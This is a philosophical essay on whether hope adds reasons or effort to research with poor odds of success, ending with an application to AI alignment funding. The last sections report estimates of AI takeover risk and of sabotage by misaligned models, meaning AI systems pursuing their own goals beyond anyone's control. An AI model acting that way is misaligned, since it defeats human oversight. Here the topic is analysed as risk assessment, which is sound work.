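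Klemick answers that the general must plan as if he can win to have any chance of winning, whereas once the woman has her ticket, nothing else she does can make it more likely to win. One could object that she must pay the deposit to own the mansion, so acting as if she will win is a necessary means to something she wants. Klemick therefore adds that it is more reasonable to pursue an uncertain goal when the evidence is neutral about whether one can reach it, and when reaching it is vital. Neutral evidence alone is not enough. If there were only two tickets, the evidence would be evenly balanced, but paying the deposit would still be foolish because plenty of other houses would make her happy, while the general has no substitute for his country.

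A simpler explanation of why she shouldn't pay is that she can wait for the draw and pay the deposit afterwards. Paying early gains her almost nothing and will probably lose her the money. The general can't delay in this way, because attacking is the only way to find out whether the position can fall. This explanation uses only probabilities, values and the option of waiting, all of which any expected-value calculation already includes.

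Klemick limits this argument. The whist player may choose her card on the assumption that the cards lie well, but she shouldn't use that assumption to decide whether to bet on the hand. Similarly, a researcher may design her experiments as if her problem is soluble, but she shouldn't borrow money against a future patent or tell a funder that a solution is coming. Philip Pettit's account of hope as acting as if the outcome were more likely than one thinks needs a similar limit.

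The argument is strongest for inquiry in general. Klemick argues that people who didn't accept that inquiry can ever discover truths would stop inquiring and suspend their existing beliefs. They would then have no basis for judging any action reasonable, so discovering truths is as vital as a goal can be. Evidence can't count against the possibility of discovering truths either, because any such evidence would itself be a truth that inquiry had discovered.

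Neither point carries over to every particular problem. A long run of failures can be good evidence that a problem has no solution, and most problems are not vital. Klemick accepts this, and holds that a person may hope a question has an answer, and act on that hope, if there are strong practical reasons to investigate it and no evidence that it lacks one. If the practical reasons are weak, the person shouldn't investigate the question and so doesn't need the hope. The hope therefore depends on the practical reasons, which will mostly be the stakes that a defender of the redundancy argument would put into the calculation. Klemick's test also leaves out whether the same people could serve another vital goal better. This matters for a medical researcher, who can choose among many deadly diseases, though not for the general, who has only one position to take.

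It isn't clear that an inquirer has to hope for a solution. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible, and he did not need to hope for a construction to do so. Peirce could reply that Lindemann still hoped to settle whether one existed. That seems right, but hoping to settle a question is a much weaker requirement than hoping for a solution. A researcher who would be almost as pleased to prove her problem insoluble can meet the weaker requirement without any hope of solving it.

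### Is this expected value in other words?

In Peirce's fight to the death, nothing the man does matters if he is too weak. An expected-value calculation gives the same advice. Suppose a problem has a 2% chance of being soluble. If it is soluble, trying to solve it is worth 100 more than doing something else. (The 100 already allows for the chance of failing at a soluble problem.) If it is insoluble, all options are worth 0. Trying then has an expected value of

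0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0 = 2,

and doing something else has an expected value of 0. The insoluble cases add the same amount to both options, so the researcher can leave them out and plan as if the problem is soluble.

Leaving them out also means that she doesn't need to know the probability of success, because trying would come out ahead whether it was 1% or one in a billion. In the earlier discussion of deep uncertainty, high stakes settled the choice only when there was a definite minimum probability of success, because the project used up resources whether or not it worked. If those resources would be worthless when the problem is insoluble, any probability above zero is enough. Peirce's pattern of reasoning can therefore justify research when nobody can defend an estimate of that probability, which an ordinary expected-value calculation often cannot do.

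But resources are rarely worthless. The insoluble cases return to the sum as soon as the researcher could do something useful in them.

| Option | If the problem is soluble (2%) | If it is insoluble (98%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to solve it | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Alternative worth 1 if it is insoluble | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Alternative worth 3 if it is insoluble | 0 | 3 | 2.94 |

Trying beats the alternative worth 1 and loses to the one worth 3. Someone who simply assumed that the problem was soluble would compare 100 with 0 both times and try both times, so she would make a mistake in the second case. In general, if the alternative is worth *b* in the insoluble case, trying is better only when the chance that the problem is soluble is above

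*b* / (100 + *b*).

For an alternative worth 1 this is just under 1%, and for one worth 3 it is about 2.9%. She needs to know whether the probability is nearer 1% or 3%, and she can't find that out by hoping for a solution.

Even the whist player may have something to lose. Each trick above six is worth a point. Suppose her side has won four of the first ten tricks. A bold lead will win all three remaining tricks if the cards lie well, which gives her side one point, and lose all three if they don't, which gives her opponents three. A safe lead will win exactly one trick, which gives her opponents two points. Compared with the safe lead, the bold lead improves her result by three points if the cards lie well and worsens it by one if they don't, so she should make it only if the chance that they lie well is more than 25%. Peirce's advice is right if she cares only about which side scores.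 Similarly, the general might have troops who could cover an evacuation, and they would be most useful there if the position can't be taken.

This is why Klemick's argument works better for inquiry in general than for any one problem. If inquiry never discovers anything, nobody can identify a better use of their time, so there is no alternative to put in the table. But physicists could spend their careers on better batteries if fusion alone is impossible.

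It also separates two decisions that are easily confused when a researcher is said to "assume" that a problem is soluble. Once a researcher has decided to work on a problem, it usually makes sense to choose experiments as if it is soluble, since most experiments, other than those that test solubility, would be wasted if it isn't. Deciding whether to work on the problem at all requires comparing it with the alternatives. Peirce's hope is a good guide to choosing experiments but a bad guide to choosing the problem. Even when choosing experiments, a person who never felt hopeful could reach the same plan by noticing which terms cancel when the expected values are compared.

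### Death with dignity

Writers on AI have argued about the same pattern of reasoning. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to work on alignment, published the "Death with Dignity" post. The title was partly an April Fools' joke, but he meant the pessimism. He thought that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment before someone built an AI that killed everyone, and that people would struggle to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival would only take it from 0% to 0%. (Opinions differ more widely today, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that some researchers now think most of the work is done.)

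Yudkowsky proposed that people stop focusing their emotions on survival and try instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity in terms of humanity's log-odds of survival, the same scale that Forethought used for the city council. Doubling the odds always adds one bit of dignity, so going from one chance in a million to two in a million adds about as much as going from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from one third to one half.

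On this scale a researcher can see that she is making progress even when the probability rounds to zero. Using it doesn't change which plan is best for survival, because whatever raises the probability also raises the log-odds. But when a project's outcome is uncertain, she should average the probabilities before converting to log-odds, because averaging the bits can favor the wrong project. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a safe project would raise it to 0.4%, a gain of two bits. A risky project has an even chance of raising it to 0.8%, a gain of three bits, and otherwise does nothing. The risky project gains only 1.5 bits on average, but it gives a 0.45% chance of survival, which is higher than the safe project's 0.4%.

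Log-odds also don't help a researcher decide whether to work on alignment or on something else. Gaining one bit raises the chance of survival by about 17 percentage points when that chance is one third, but by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point when it is one in a million. To compare alignment work with curing a disease, she has to convert her bits back into probability. Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He says he fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where the same effort moves the probability most, and that he has since eased off a little.

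The post also criticizes an argument that sounds very much like Peirce's. Someone has a clever scheme for saving the world and knows that it will probably fail, but reasons that everyone will die if it does, so they may as well act as if it will work. The best of Yudkowsky's several replies is that humanity might survive even if this one scheme fails. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will probably be because something turned out unexpectedly well and people who had kept a clear view of their situation were ready to use it. Preparing for such a surprise is valuable if the scheme fails, so the schemer is wrong to put a zero in the table for that case.

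Another reply is that people who make one convenient assumption tend to make more. Each time they get bad news, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they might as well assume it is false. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 1%. Yudkowsky says that even if expected value could justify betting everything on one improbable assumption, a person could do it only once, and people who reason this way don't keep count. He adds that desperate schemes are often harmful, and that they take people and money away from more realistic work.

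Yudkowsky agrees with Peirce that needing something to be true is no evidence for it, and that poor odds are no reason to stop. But he refuses to let the assumption of success guide the work. The general in Peirce's example plans on the assumption that he can take the position, while Yudkowsky wants people to plan for the world they expect and to improve their chances from there. On the standard account he still hopes for humanity's survival, because he wants it and gives it some chance, even though he tells his readers not to get their hopes up.

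His critics mostly disliked the attitude rather than the arithmetic. One commenter said that aiming for a dignified death amounted to giving up emotionally, and doubted that they would fight as hard for it. Another defended the post by imagining someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because the value would be immense. He grows more pessimistic over the years, but the stakes seem too high for him to stop. The commenter thought he should lower his ambitions and perhaps invent flying cars. That is the right answer for the inventor, who has other useful work to do if time travel is impossible. It is less obviously right for someone who thinks unaligned AI will kill everyone within a few years, because there would be little time to benefit from a more modest project.

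### Playing to your outs

Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's goal of raising the log-odds and, for the sake of argument, his pessimism, but disagrees about the frame of mind. "Dying with dignity" usually makes people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting, and Ladish finds that discouraging. The alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind does better to work out which cards, if drawn, would still make it possible to win than to limit the damage, which usually just means losing more slowly. These cards are the player's outs, and a good player prepares for one of them to appear, even if it probably won't.

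Ladish's strategy resembles that of Peirce's whist player. Both expect to lose, and both choose the move that will succeed if circumstances turn out to be favorable. But Peirce thought that logic itself requires the hope of success, whereas Ladish values hope because it motivates people. A person could follow Ladish's strategy without hope, and some of Yudkowsky's readers presumably do.

Ladish also tries to answer the warning about convenient assumptions. Researchers shouldn't bet on one unlikely scheme just because they want it to work. But a successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to come together in time. This is close to Klemick's idea of a necessary means. If humanity can't survive without some piece of work, then doing it can't be a bet on the wrong route to survival, though the work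 may still achieve nothing.

It is hard to know what is necessary. In Peirce's example, each player holds three cards, so the player on lead can't see nine. Those nine can be divided among the other three hands in 1,680 ways, and in principle she could list them all. Commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* object that nobody can make such a list for AI. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin outs they haven't noticed. For example, someone who believes the only hope is to buy more time may adopt a reckless plan for slowing AI down, without asking whether a colleague might be close to a solution. One commenter adds that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so the harm from only a few such people would outweigh the good the slogan does for everyone else.

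Ladish replies that finding outs is hard, but no harder than finding ways to add dignity, and that in most futures where humanity survives, somebody will have found an out and played to it. Ladish knew of no outs at the time and was working on things that one might require. That is a sensible way to act on Peirce's hope when no out is known, but Yudkowsky recommends the same thing, since the best preparation for a surprise is to have skills and resources that many different solutions would need.

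A researcher tempted to assume that her approach will work could first write down what she would do if she knew that it wouldn't. If she can't think of anything worth doing, she loses nothing by making the assumption and may as well make it. If she has a good answer, her assumption was leaving out that alternative, and she needs at least a rough probability that her approach will work before she can turn the alternative down.

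## If hope adds no reason, does it add effort?

A researcher can decide that a project is worth doing and still find it hard to keep doing it. A 2% chance of success that looked good enough when she did the calculation may discourage her after her third experiment fails. Cheshire Calhoun denies that hope gives people any further reason to act, but thinks it plays a role at this stage, after they have decided that a pursuit is worth it.

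Calhoun's explanation is that when the odds are poor, people tend to see their current effort as likely to be wasted, and they lose motivation. Besides their explicit beliefs, people have a mostly unreflective sense of how the future will go, and a hopeful person's sense of it includes success. Kauppinen (2019), in a review of Calhoun's *Doing Valuable Time*, describes this as tacitly picturing things working out. Without that picture, the fear of wasting effort can stop people from even starting a risky project.

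Rioux finds this sense of the future rather mysterious, since it has definite content but isn't a belief, and some of its signs, such as picturing success, could just as well be signs of wanting it. The point about waste seems right, though, and it suggests a remedy besides hope. If a researcher plans her experiments so that even a failure yields a useful method or data set, she has less reason to think of her effort as wasted.

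### Planning for $110,000

A simpler account treats hope as a rule for acting. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, reaches it by first considering precaution. Suppose a homeowner has agreed to pay a builder $100,000 for work on her house. The usual advice is to make every related decision, about furniture for example, as if the work will cost about $110,000. She can still think $100,000 is more likely, but she keeps that belief out of her planning. The rule is useful even if she comes to expect the higher figure, because expectations change. If a material gets cheaper one morning, she still plans for $110,000.

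Decision theory can lead to the same plan. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of an overrun and that keeping $10,000 in reserve reduces her comfort by 1 unit. If an overrun with no reserve would reduce it by 3 units, the expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so she shouldn't keep the reserve. Pettit suggests that the advice may shock her into realising how bad an overrun would be. If she then raises her estimate of the damage to 10 units, the expected loss is 2 and she should keep the reserve, even though she still puts the chance of an overrun at 20%.

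One could therefore just tell her to use her own probabilities and remember how much she would hate an overrun. Pettit gives two reasons why the rule is better. First, most people don't know decision theory, and couldn't state their own probabilities and utilities if they did, whereas anyone can plan for $110,000. Second, under the decision-theoretic instruction her plans would shift with every change in her estimates, while the rule gives her a fixed amount to plan for.

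Hope has the same form in Pettit's account, except that it guards against losing heart. A researcher with low confidence may stop trying, which ensures that she fails. Even when a person can't affect the outcome, as with some illnesses, low confidence can sap the energy she needs for other things. A hopeful person responds by acting as if the outcome she hopes for will happen, or has a good chance of happening, whatever she believes about the odds. Acting this way also helps people who are fairly optimistic, because their confidence will go up and down too.

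Pettit considers a venture with a 10% chance of success. Many people find such odds depressing, and their low spirits reduce the chance further. Someone who takes heart can give success "the 10 percent chance it really has". On this view, hope keeps the chance from falling below 10% but doesn't raise it above that. An expected-value calculation that uses the 10% figure therefore already assumes that the person keeps trying. If a funder bases its estimate on earlier projects whose staff stayed hopeful, and then adds a bonus for hope, it counts the hope twice.

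Pettit denies that any of this involves self-deception. A homeowner can say openly that she trusts her builder's price and is planning for a higher one. A patient can admit that the odds are poor and ask his friends not to recite them. Researchers are less free to avoid the evidence than patients are. A patient who can't act on the evidence may lose little by refusing to hear it, but a large part of a researcher's job is finding out whether an approach is working.

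Pettit argues that groups need the same kind of rule. Members of a team will do their share only if they expect the others to do theirs, and evidence about other people's intentions is seldom steady enough to support that expectation. So they openly agree to act as if everyone will contribute and the joint effort will succeed. The group breaks up when members return to their own, less optimistic estimates. A research field could lose a real chance of success if each researcher left because she expected the others to leave. But salaries and long contracts could also reassure researchers that their colleagues will stay, whether or not anyone hoped.

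The comparison with the builder may make hope look too easy. As *Hope and Agency* points out, only $10,000 is at stake in the renovation, and people facing a serious illness may be too frightened to adopt a rule. The essay also argues that people can't simply decide to hope. Anyone who hopes knows that the outcome is not fully in her power and feels exposed to disappointment, whereas Pettit's rule is supposed to put her back in control. Someone waiting in a hospital while a person she loves has an operation that will probably fail may hope intensely, but it would be jarring to find her planning the homecoming.

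If this is right, Pettit's rule may still work, but the rule itself produces the extra effort. A researcher could follow it without feeling hopeful, much as a homeowner can plan for $110,000 without feeling afraid.

The two rules also have very different consequences when their assumptions prove false. If the building work comes in at $100,000, the homeowner has $10,000 left to spend. If a researcher with a 2% chance of success acts in every respect as if she will succeed, she has a 98% chance of having made the wrong arrangements. She can avoid most of this by being hopeful in the laboratory and cautious with her savings, as Klemick's account of acting as if also requires.

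### Odds that are good enough

Adrienne Martin thinks Pettit misdescribes hopeful people. In her view, they look at the actual odds and find them good enough, rather than acting as if the odds were better. Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, explains the objection by noting that Bess, the patient who says that a chance below 1% keeps her going, may still prepare for her death to spare her family trouble. If hoping meant acting as if the drug would probably work, such preparations would count against Bess's hope, and they plainly don't. Pettit could reply that Bess need only act that way in some parts of her life, but then he would have to explain which parts.

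In *How We Hope* (2014), Martin keeps the desire and belief of the standard account and adds two steps. Bess takes the small chance of a cure as permission to make plans, imagine recovery and look forward to it. She then treats her desire for a cure, and the benefits of being cured, as reasons to do these things. Alan, the other patient, seldom appeals to his hope to justify what he does or how he feels.

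For Martin, the 1% chance only allows the desire to count as a reason. It is not itself a reason for anything, as Stonestreet stresses in a review of *How We Hope*. Bess must base her estimate on the evidence, and she would be irrational to call it 20%. How she uses the estimate depends on her other aims, so the same 1% may permit one patient to plan for the future and another only to daydream.

Martin doesn't regard hope as a special source of motivation either. She thinks it works largely through the imagination. In one of her examples, which Rioux retells, a young writer who hopes to have a baby pictures herself working on a novel while the baby naps. She realises that motherhood might give her new emotions to write about, which gives her another reason to want a child. But imagining can also reveal drawbacks and weaken the desire. Rioux takes this as a sign that the account can't explain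 why hopeful people reliably persevere. This effect could still help a researcher. If she pictures the solution in detail and realises that hardly anyone would use it, she should lower the value she assigns to it.

The expected-value test already provides something close to the permission Martin describes. If a project passes the test with a 2% chance of success, those odds are good enough, and the researcher may plan around them. Martin's account goes further because a private aim, such as peace of mind, can make the odds good enough for hopeful activity even when the project fails the test. That might permit an inventor to daydream about a perpetual motion machine, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to fund the work.

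Critics doubt that people have so much control over their hopes. As Milona notes, someone may hope to mend a relationship with an abusive partner while being ashamed of that hope and refusing to act on it. Martin thinks that people can come to see poor odds as permitting hope because seeing them that way would be useful. She compares this to learning to see a landscape in an abstract painting, and even allows that it could be rational to see the duck-rabbit drawing as a lamp post if offered a million dollars to do so. *Hope and Agency* replies that what matters is whether anyone could. It adds that a person who knows she is permitting herself to hope only because it is useful may find that she still doesn't hope. If she hides this reason from herself, she is deceiving herself after all. Telling discouraged researchers to be more hopeful may therefore achieve very little.

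### What the extra effort is worth

Suppose that a solution is worth 5,000 researcher-years, and that hope raises the chance of finding it from 2% to 3% by keeping people at work. (These figures are invented.) The hope is then worth

(0.03 − 0.02) × 5,000 = 50 researcher-years,

less the cost of any bias it brings. Here expected value justifies the hope, rather than the reverse. It would justify a better microscope in exactly the same way if the microscope raised the chance by as much.

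Hope can still decide whether a project passes the test. If the work costs 120 researcher-years, its net value is −20 without hope and +30 with it. A defender of hope could fairly say that this research is worth doing only if the researchers are hopeful. That is because hope makes success likelier, just as a microscope does for a project that needs one, but hope is harder to supply. A funder can use the 3% figure only if it has grounds to expect that the researchers will stay hopeful, and if people can't hope at will, a promise to do so is not enough.

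Hope may also help people to act on expected values that they already accept. Bovens (2021), in a chapter called *Hope*, retells a story of the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague a bet on a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused a single toss but was willing to take a hundred. One toss has an expected gain of

0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50,

so anyone who can easily afford to lose $100 should accept it. Bovens thinks people refuse because they fix on the possible loss, and that hope corrects this by turning their attention to the gain. Fear does the same job when a bad gamble looks tempting. On this view, hope and fear both help people to follow a calculation that neither of them can replace, since a hopeful person still has to know which gambles are good.

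Researchers may need this help more than Samuelson's colleague did. Over a hundred tosses, he would have lost money overall only if he lost at least 67 of them, which happens less than once in 2,000 times. A researcher who takes on five independent projects in her career, each with a 2% chance of success, has about a 90% chance of solving nothing, so she can't count on eventual success to console her.

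Bovens thinks that hoping always involves picturing the outcome, and that picturing it often leads people to look for ways of reaching it. Sometimes they find that they wanted something else. A journalist who hopes for a Pulitzer Prize may realise that she wanted recognition, or a more rewarding working life, and that there are better ways to get it. Similarly, someone who hopes to cure a disease may come to think that preventing it would do as well and be easier. Her hope would then have helped her see what she was giving up by pursuing a cure.

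Some of hope's value doesn't depend on results. In a 1999 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bovens argued that hoping teaches people about themselves and is part of loving someone, because love partly consists of spending time thinking about the other person's well-being. In *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, Blöser and Stahl (2017) argue that certain hopes are worth having because they help sustain a person's sense of who she is. A researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure might lose much of that sense if she stopped hoping for one. This benefit is real, but it goes to her and not to the patients, and she might keep the hope after moving to more useful work.

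### Do hopeful people try harder?

The calculation above assumes that hope increases effort. Much of the psychological research is of little use for testing this at low odds because it measures something closer to confidence. Charles Snyder, whose approach is the most influential, defines hope as a sense that one is pursuing one's goals successfully and can see ways to reach them. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia object that this is a general trait, not hope for a particular outcome, and that it is hard to distinguish from optimism. A researcher who puts her chance of success at 2% might score low on such a measure however much she hoped.

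Bury (2017), in *The Psychology of Hope*, used nine studies to distinguish hope from optimism. When people thought an outcome unlikely, they rated their hope significantly higher than their optimism. Optimism rose linearly as success seemed more likely. Among people with a greater personal stake in the outcome, hope followed a cubic curve, rising sharply while success was still unlikely. People tend to confuse hope with optimism when prospects are good, which Bury attributes to how they use the words, not to any real equivalence.

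These results fit the standard account fairly well. A person who wants something badly enough can hope for it strongly without expecting it, even when the chance is small. The results also suggest that a small improvement in very poor odds may raise morale a lot, though only among people who care about the outcome.

Bury then looked at behaviour, including action against climate change. Among people with more at stake, hope when the odds were low tended to accompany more action towards the goal, greater persistence after negative feedback, and behaviour that lasted. Bury describes these as associations, which do not establish that hope produced the effort. People who care more may both hope more and work harder. People who have kept going for a long time may also report more hope, because hope helps them make sense of what they have done.

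A good test would raise hope in some people, chosen at random, without changing their stake in the outcome or their estimate of the odds. This is hard because most ways of encouraging people also make success seem more likely, and that might explain any extra effort. Medical evidence has a similar problem. Bury cites research linking hope with better recovery after surgery and closer adherence to rehabilitation, but patients who are recovering well have more reason to hope. Pettit concedes that the common belief that hopeful people cope better with illness is anecdotal.

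Persistence also doesn't guarantee success. If people keep going after negative feedback, hope may have stopped them from quitting too early or made them quit too late, and measuring persistence alone doesn't show which. So although Bury's studies make it more plausible that hope adds effort, the extra percentage point in the calculation remains a guess.

### What hope can cost

Hope can make people overestimate the chance of getting what they hope for. Bovens suggests two reasons. People who vividly imagine success may mistake what they imagine for evidence, much as adults confuse real childhood memories with stories they heard later. People also generalise too freely from cases where hoping may help, such as jumping a creek, to cases where it can't, such as wanting sunshine for a picnic.

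Hope may improve a researcher's chance of solving a soluble problem, but it can't affect whether the problem is soluble. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of being soluble, and a researcher would solve it 20% of the time if it were. Her overall chance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If hope makes her work better, it may raise the 20% to 30% and her overall chance to 3%. But even perfect effort couldn't raise her overall chance above 10%, because that is the chance that a solution exists.

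An inflated estimate does most of its harm through the decisions that depend on it, especially the decision to stop. Suppose hope raises a project's chance of success from 2% to 3%, but also keeps a team of ten at work for years after they should have left if the project fails. If they achieve nothing in that time and could have produced ordinary value elsewhere, each extra year wastes an expected 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 researcher-years.

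| Extra years before the team stops | Expected cost (researcher-years) | Net value of the hope (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 19 | 31 |
| 4 | 39 | 11 |
| 6 | 58 | −8 |

About five extra years of work would cancel out the benefit of hope. That limit would be much shorter if hope raised the chance of success by less. An increase of only a tenth of a percentage point would be worth 5 researcher-years, which the team would use up in about six months.

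Pettit's rule doesn't change a person's probability estimate, but it could still make her stop too late. One advantage of the rule is that she ignores the ups and downs in the evidence, but she may then not notice when bad results are no longer followed by good ones. Morton and Paul's resilient believer at least keeps a tally of bad news. A team that wants the benefits of Pettit's rule could have someone else keep that tally. The researchers would act as if their approach had a good chance, while a colleague with no stake in it reviewed the results once a year and decided whether the work should continue.

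At low odds, neglecting a second plan can be an even worse mistake. A fallback is useful only if the main project fails, so people are most likely to need one in the same projects where they are most likely to need hope. Suppose a project has a 3% chance of success and a fallback would be worth 60 researcher-years after a failure. A team that is too hopeful to prepare one has an expected loss of 0.97 × 60, or about 58 researcher-years, which is more than the 50 that its hope added. If the project had a 90% chance of success, the expected loss would be only 6.

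Hope can also make it easier to put off unpleasant discoveries. In one of Bovens's examples, a person who hopes that a mark on the skin is harmless doesn't have it checked for cancer. A researcher might likewise postpone the experiment that could show that an approach is useless. Bovens also thinks that people who have pictured something in detail feel its absence as a loss. A researcher who has imagined the solution for ten years may find failure harder to bear than a colleague who hasn't, and may be in worse shape for her next project.

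### Working without hope

Plenty of people work hard without feeling hopeful. In a discussion among people trying to reduce the risks of AI, one participant described three characters who all work hard. Alice thinks her plan is 80% likely to work and feels good about it. Bob gives his plan less than a 10% chance, but is proud of himself and his colleagues for attempting something so difficult. Carol also gives her plan less than a 10% chance, and feels frustrated, disappointed and hopeless.

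Carol may keep working because she thinks it is dignified, because she has something to protect, because she wants to impress her friends, or out of habit. Other participants added that soldiers mostly fight for the people beside them rather than for a cause. They also suggested that a person can rank her options, choose the best and then stop thinking about the odds until something important changes. This is an ordinary commitment, and it offers much of the stability of Pettit's rule without the pretence. Nate Soares, who has written about motivation for people working on AI risk, similarly defends conviction without self-deception.

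In *A Note on Hope*, an excerpt from a book about climate futures, Ayana Elizabeth Johnson finds hope rather flimsy and is baffled by the common idea that it must come before action. Albert Camus was more severe. He rejected hope for an afterlife or a future utopia, and admired Sisyphus, the figure in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill for ever, for labouring without hope. Yet Camus also admitted that it is nearly impossible to live without it. And unlike Sisyphus, who cannot choose his task, a researcher who expects to fail can ask whether another project would be more useful.

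Some philosophers would say that Carol must have hope after all. Victoria McGeer holds that a person who loses all hope stops functioning as a human being. Christopher Bobier argues that, on the standard account, anyone who deliberates about what to do must hope, since people only deliberate about things they want and think possible. Andy Mueller replies that this account of hope is too simple, and that people can deliberate without hope in any fuller sense. Bobier's argument does show that Carol hopes in the minimal sense, but everyone who shares her wish and does nothing about it also hopes in that sense, so this kind of hope can't explain why she works so hard. Pettit's kind of hope doesn't explain her effort either, because his rule guards against losing heart, and Carol has already lost heart and works anyway.

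Hope without effort is just as common. Claudia Blöser imagines a man who hopes the world will solve climate change but considers it none of his business and still flies to distant holidays every year. Katie Stockdale gives a more sympathetic example, a poor single mother with several jobs who hopes for racial and gender equality but has no time or energy to fight for it. Milona, who discusses both examples, doubts that the man really hopes if he would do nothing even when it was easy. The mother's case is more convincing. Researchers often lack time too, and more hope won't help a scientist whose teaching takes up the whole week.

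Carol's example shows that people can work without hope, but not that they work as well or for as long as people who have it. The participant who described her was trying to help people who struggled to stay motivated or avoid burnout on projects with very poor odds. Carol's frustration would probably affect her work or drive away a colleague at some point, so Bob may well achieve more on average.

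Hope should therefore be compared with the best other source of effort. The political philosopher Darrel Moellendorf has pointed out that hope rules out other attitudes that may be more useful. Suppose that hope would raise the chance of success from 2% to 3%, but that good colleagues and a firm timetable would raise it to 2.8% without any hope. Hope then adds only 0.002 × 5,000 = 10 researcher-years, and if it keeps the team of ten at work for one year too many, nearly all of that gain is lost.

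## How does the argument fare for AI alignment research today?

The example of Bob and Carol, who keep working on plans they give less than a 10% chance of success, comes from a discussion about AI risk. It is hard to say whether 10% is a reasonable figure for alignment research, because most recent estimates describe something else.

### What the estimates measure

Paul Christiano co-invented one of the main methods for training chatbots and now leads the Alignment Research Center. In lectures given in November 2026 (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. He hopes people will be more careful, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even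 with realistic policies. He also says that any number is somebody's opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past cases to consult.

The chance of an AI takeover can differ from the chance that alignment research fails. A takeover might be avoided even if researchers fail, perhaps because governments halt development in time, and it might happen even if they succeed, because a company ignores their solution. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 5% if researchers solve alignment and 90% if they don't. An overall chance of 50% then implies about a 53% chance that they fail. If the chance of a takeover without a solution is only 60%, the same overall chance implies about an 82% chance that they fail. Neither figure measures how much another researcher would help.

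AI companies publish estimates too, but about models that already exist. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not quite negligible risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers newer models, breaks the question into numbered claims and gives most of them a probability in words. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent evaluation group, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then assessed Anthropic's case.

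| Who | What they estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An AI takeover, if companies build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Bowman and colleagues | A substantial contribution to catastrophe by Anthropic's models of summer 2025 | Very low |
| Anthropic | Severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests have missed, in its models of summer 2026 | Very unlikely |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from misalignment in the same models | Low |

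None of these is a probability that researchers will solve alignment in time. Yudkowsky put that probability close to zero in his "Death with Dignity" post, while some of the researchers Transformer describes think most of the work is done. With opinions this far apart and no past cases to settle the matter, alignment looks most like a problem for which nobody can defend a single probability.

Anthropic said something similar in a March 2023 essay on its core views about AI safety. In its optimistic scenario, existing techniques were largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe was a real possibility, but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody could control systems much more capable than people, so nobody should build them. Anthropic did not say which scenario was true, and planned to find out as it went. In its current reports, it makes narrower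 claims about particular models, which are easier to check, but it no longer addresses how hard the whole problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi still judges the company by the problem's difficulty, calling it great if the problem is within reach of its methods and the outlook grim if the problem goes well beyond them.

### A high estimate and a low one

Suppose a funder is considering 100 more researcher-years of alignment work, at a cost of $30 million. The work matters only if four conditions hold: alignment is soluble in time, this work supplies what is missing, companies use the result, and using it makes a takeover less likely. The added probability of averting a takeover is the product of the figures for these four conditions. Suppose too that a takeover would kill all 8 billion people alive, though Christiano thinks it might not, and future generations would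 add to the stakes. The figures below are invented.

| Input | High | Low | Expected lives saved if only this input is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that research can solve alignment in time | 50% | 1% | 76,800 |
| Chance that these 100 researcher-years make the difference, if it can | 0.2% | 0.02% | 384,000 |
| Chance that companies use the solution | 80% | 20% | 960,000 |
| Cut in the chance of a takeover if they do | 60 points | 10 points | 640,000 |

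With every input high, the expected benefit is

0.5 × 0.002 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 8 billion = 3.84 million lives.

With every input set low, $30 million of alignment work would save an expected 320 lives. At $4,500 per death prevented, the price Mogensen used for malaria nets, the same money would save about 6,700 people. The alignment work would therefore save nearly 600 times as many lives as the nets on the high estimate and about a twentieth as many on the low one.

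The chance that research can solve alignment in time affects the result most, because people disagree about it most. But no single input is enough to make the nets the better choice. Someone who prefers them has to be pessimistic about several inputs at once, or give much more weight to sure benefits than to uncertain ones.

Even the low estimate is far above the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. It gives the whole field a 1% chance of finding a solution and, after the other steps, a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a takeover. Those are poor odds for an enormous effort, but people buy insurance against less likely events. The comparison to Pascal's mugging is fair only for someone like Yudkowsky, who puts the field's chance far lower.

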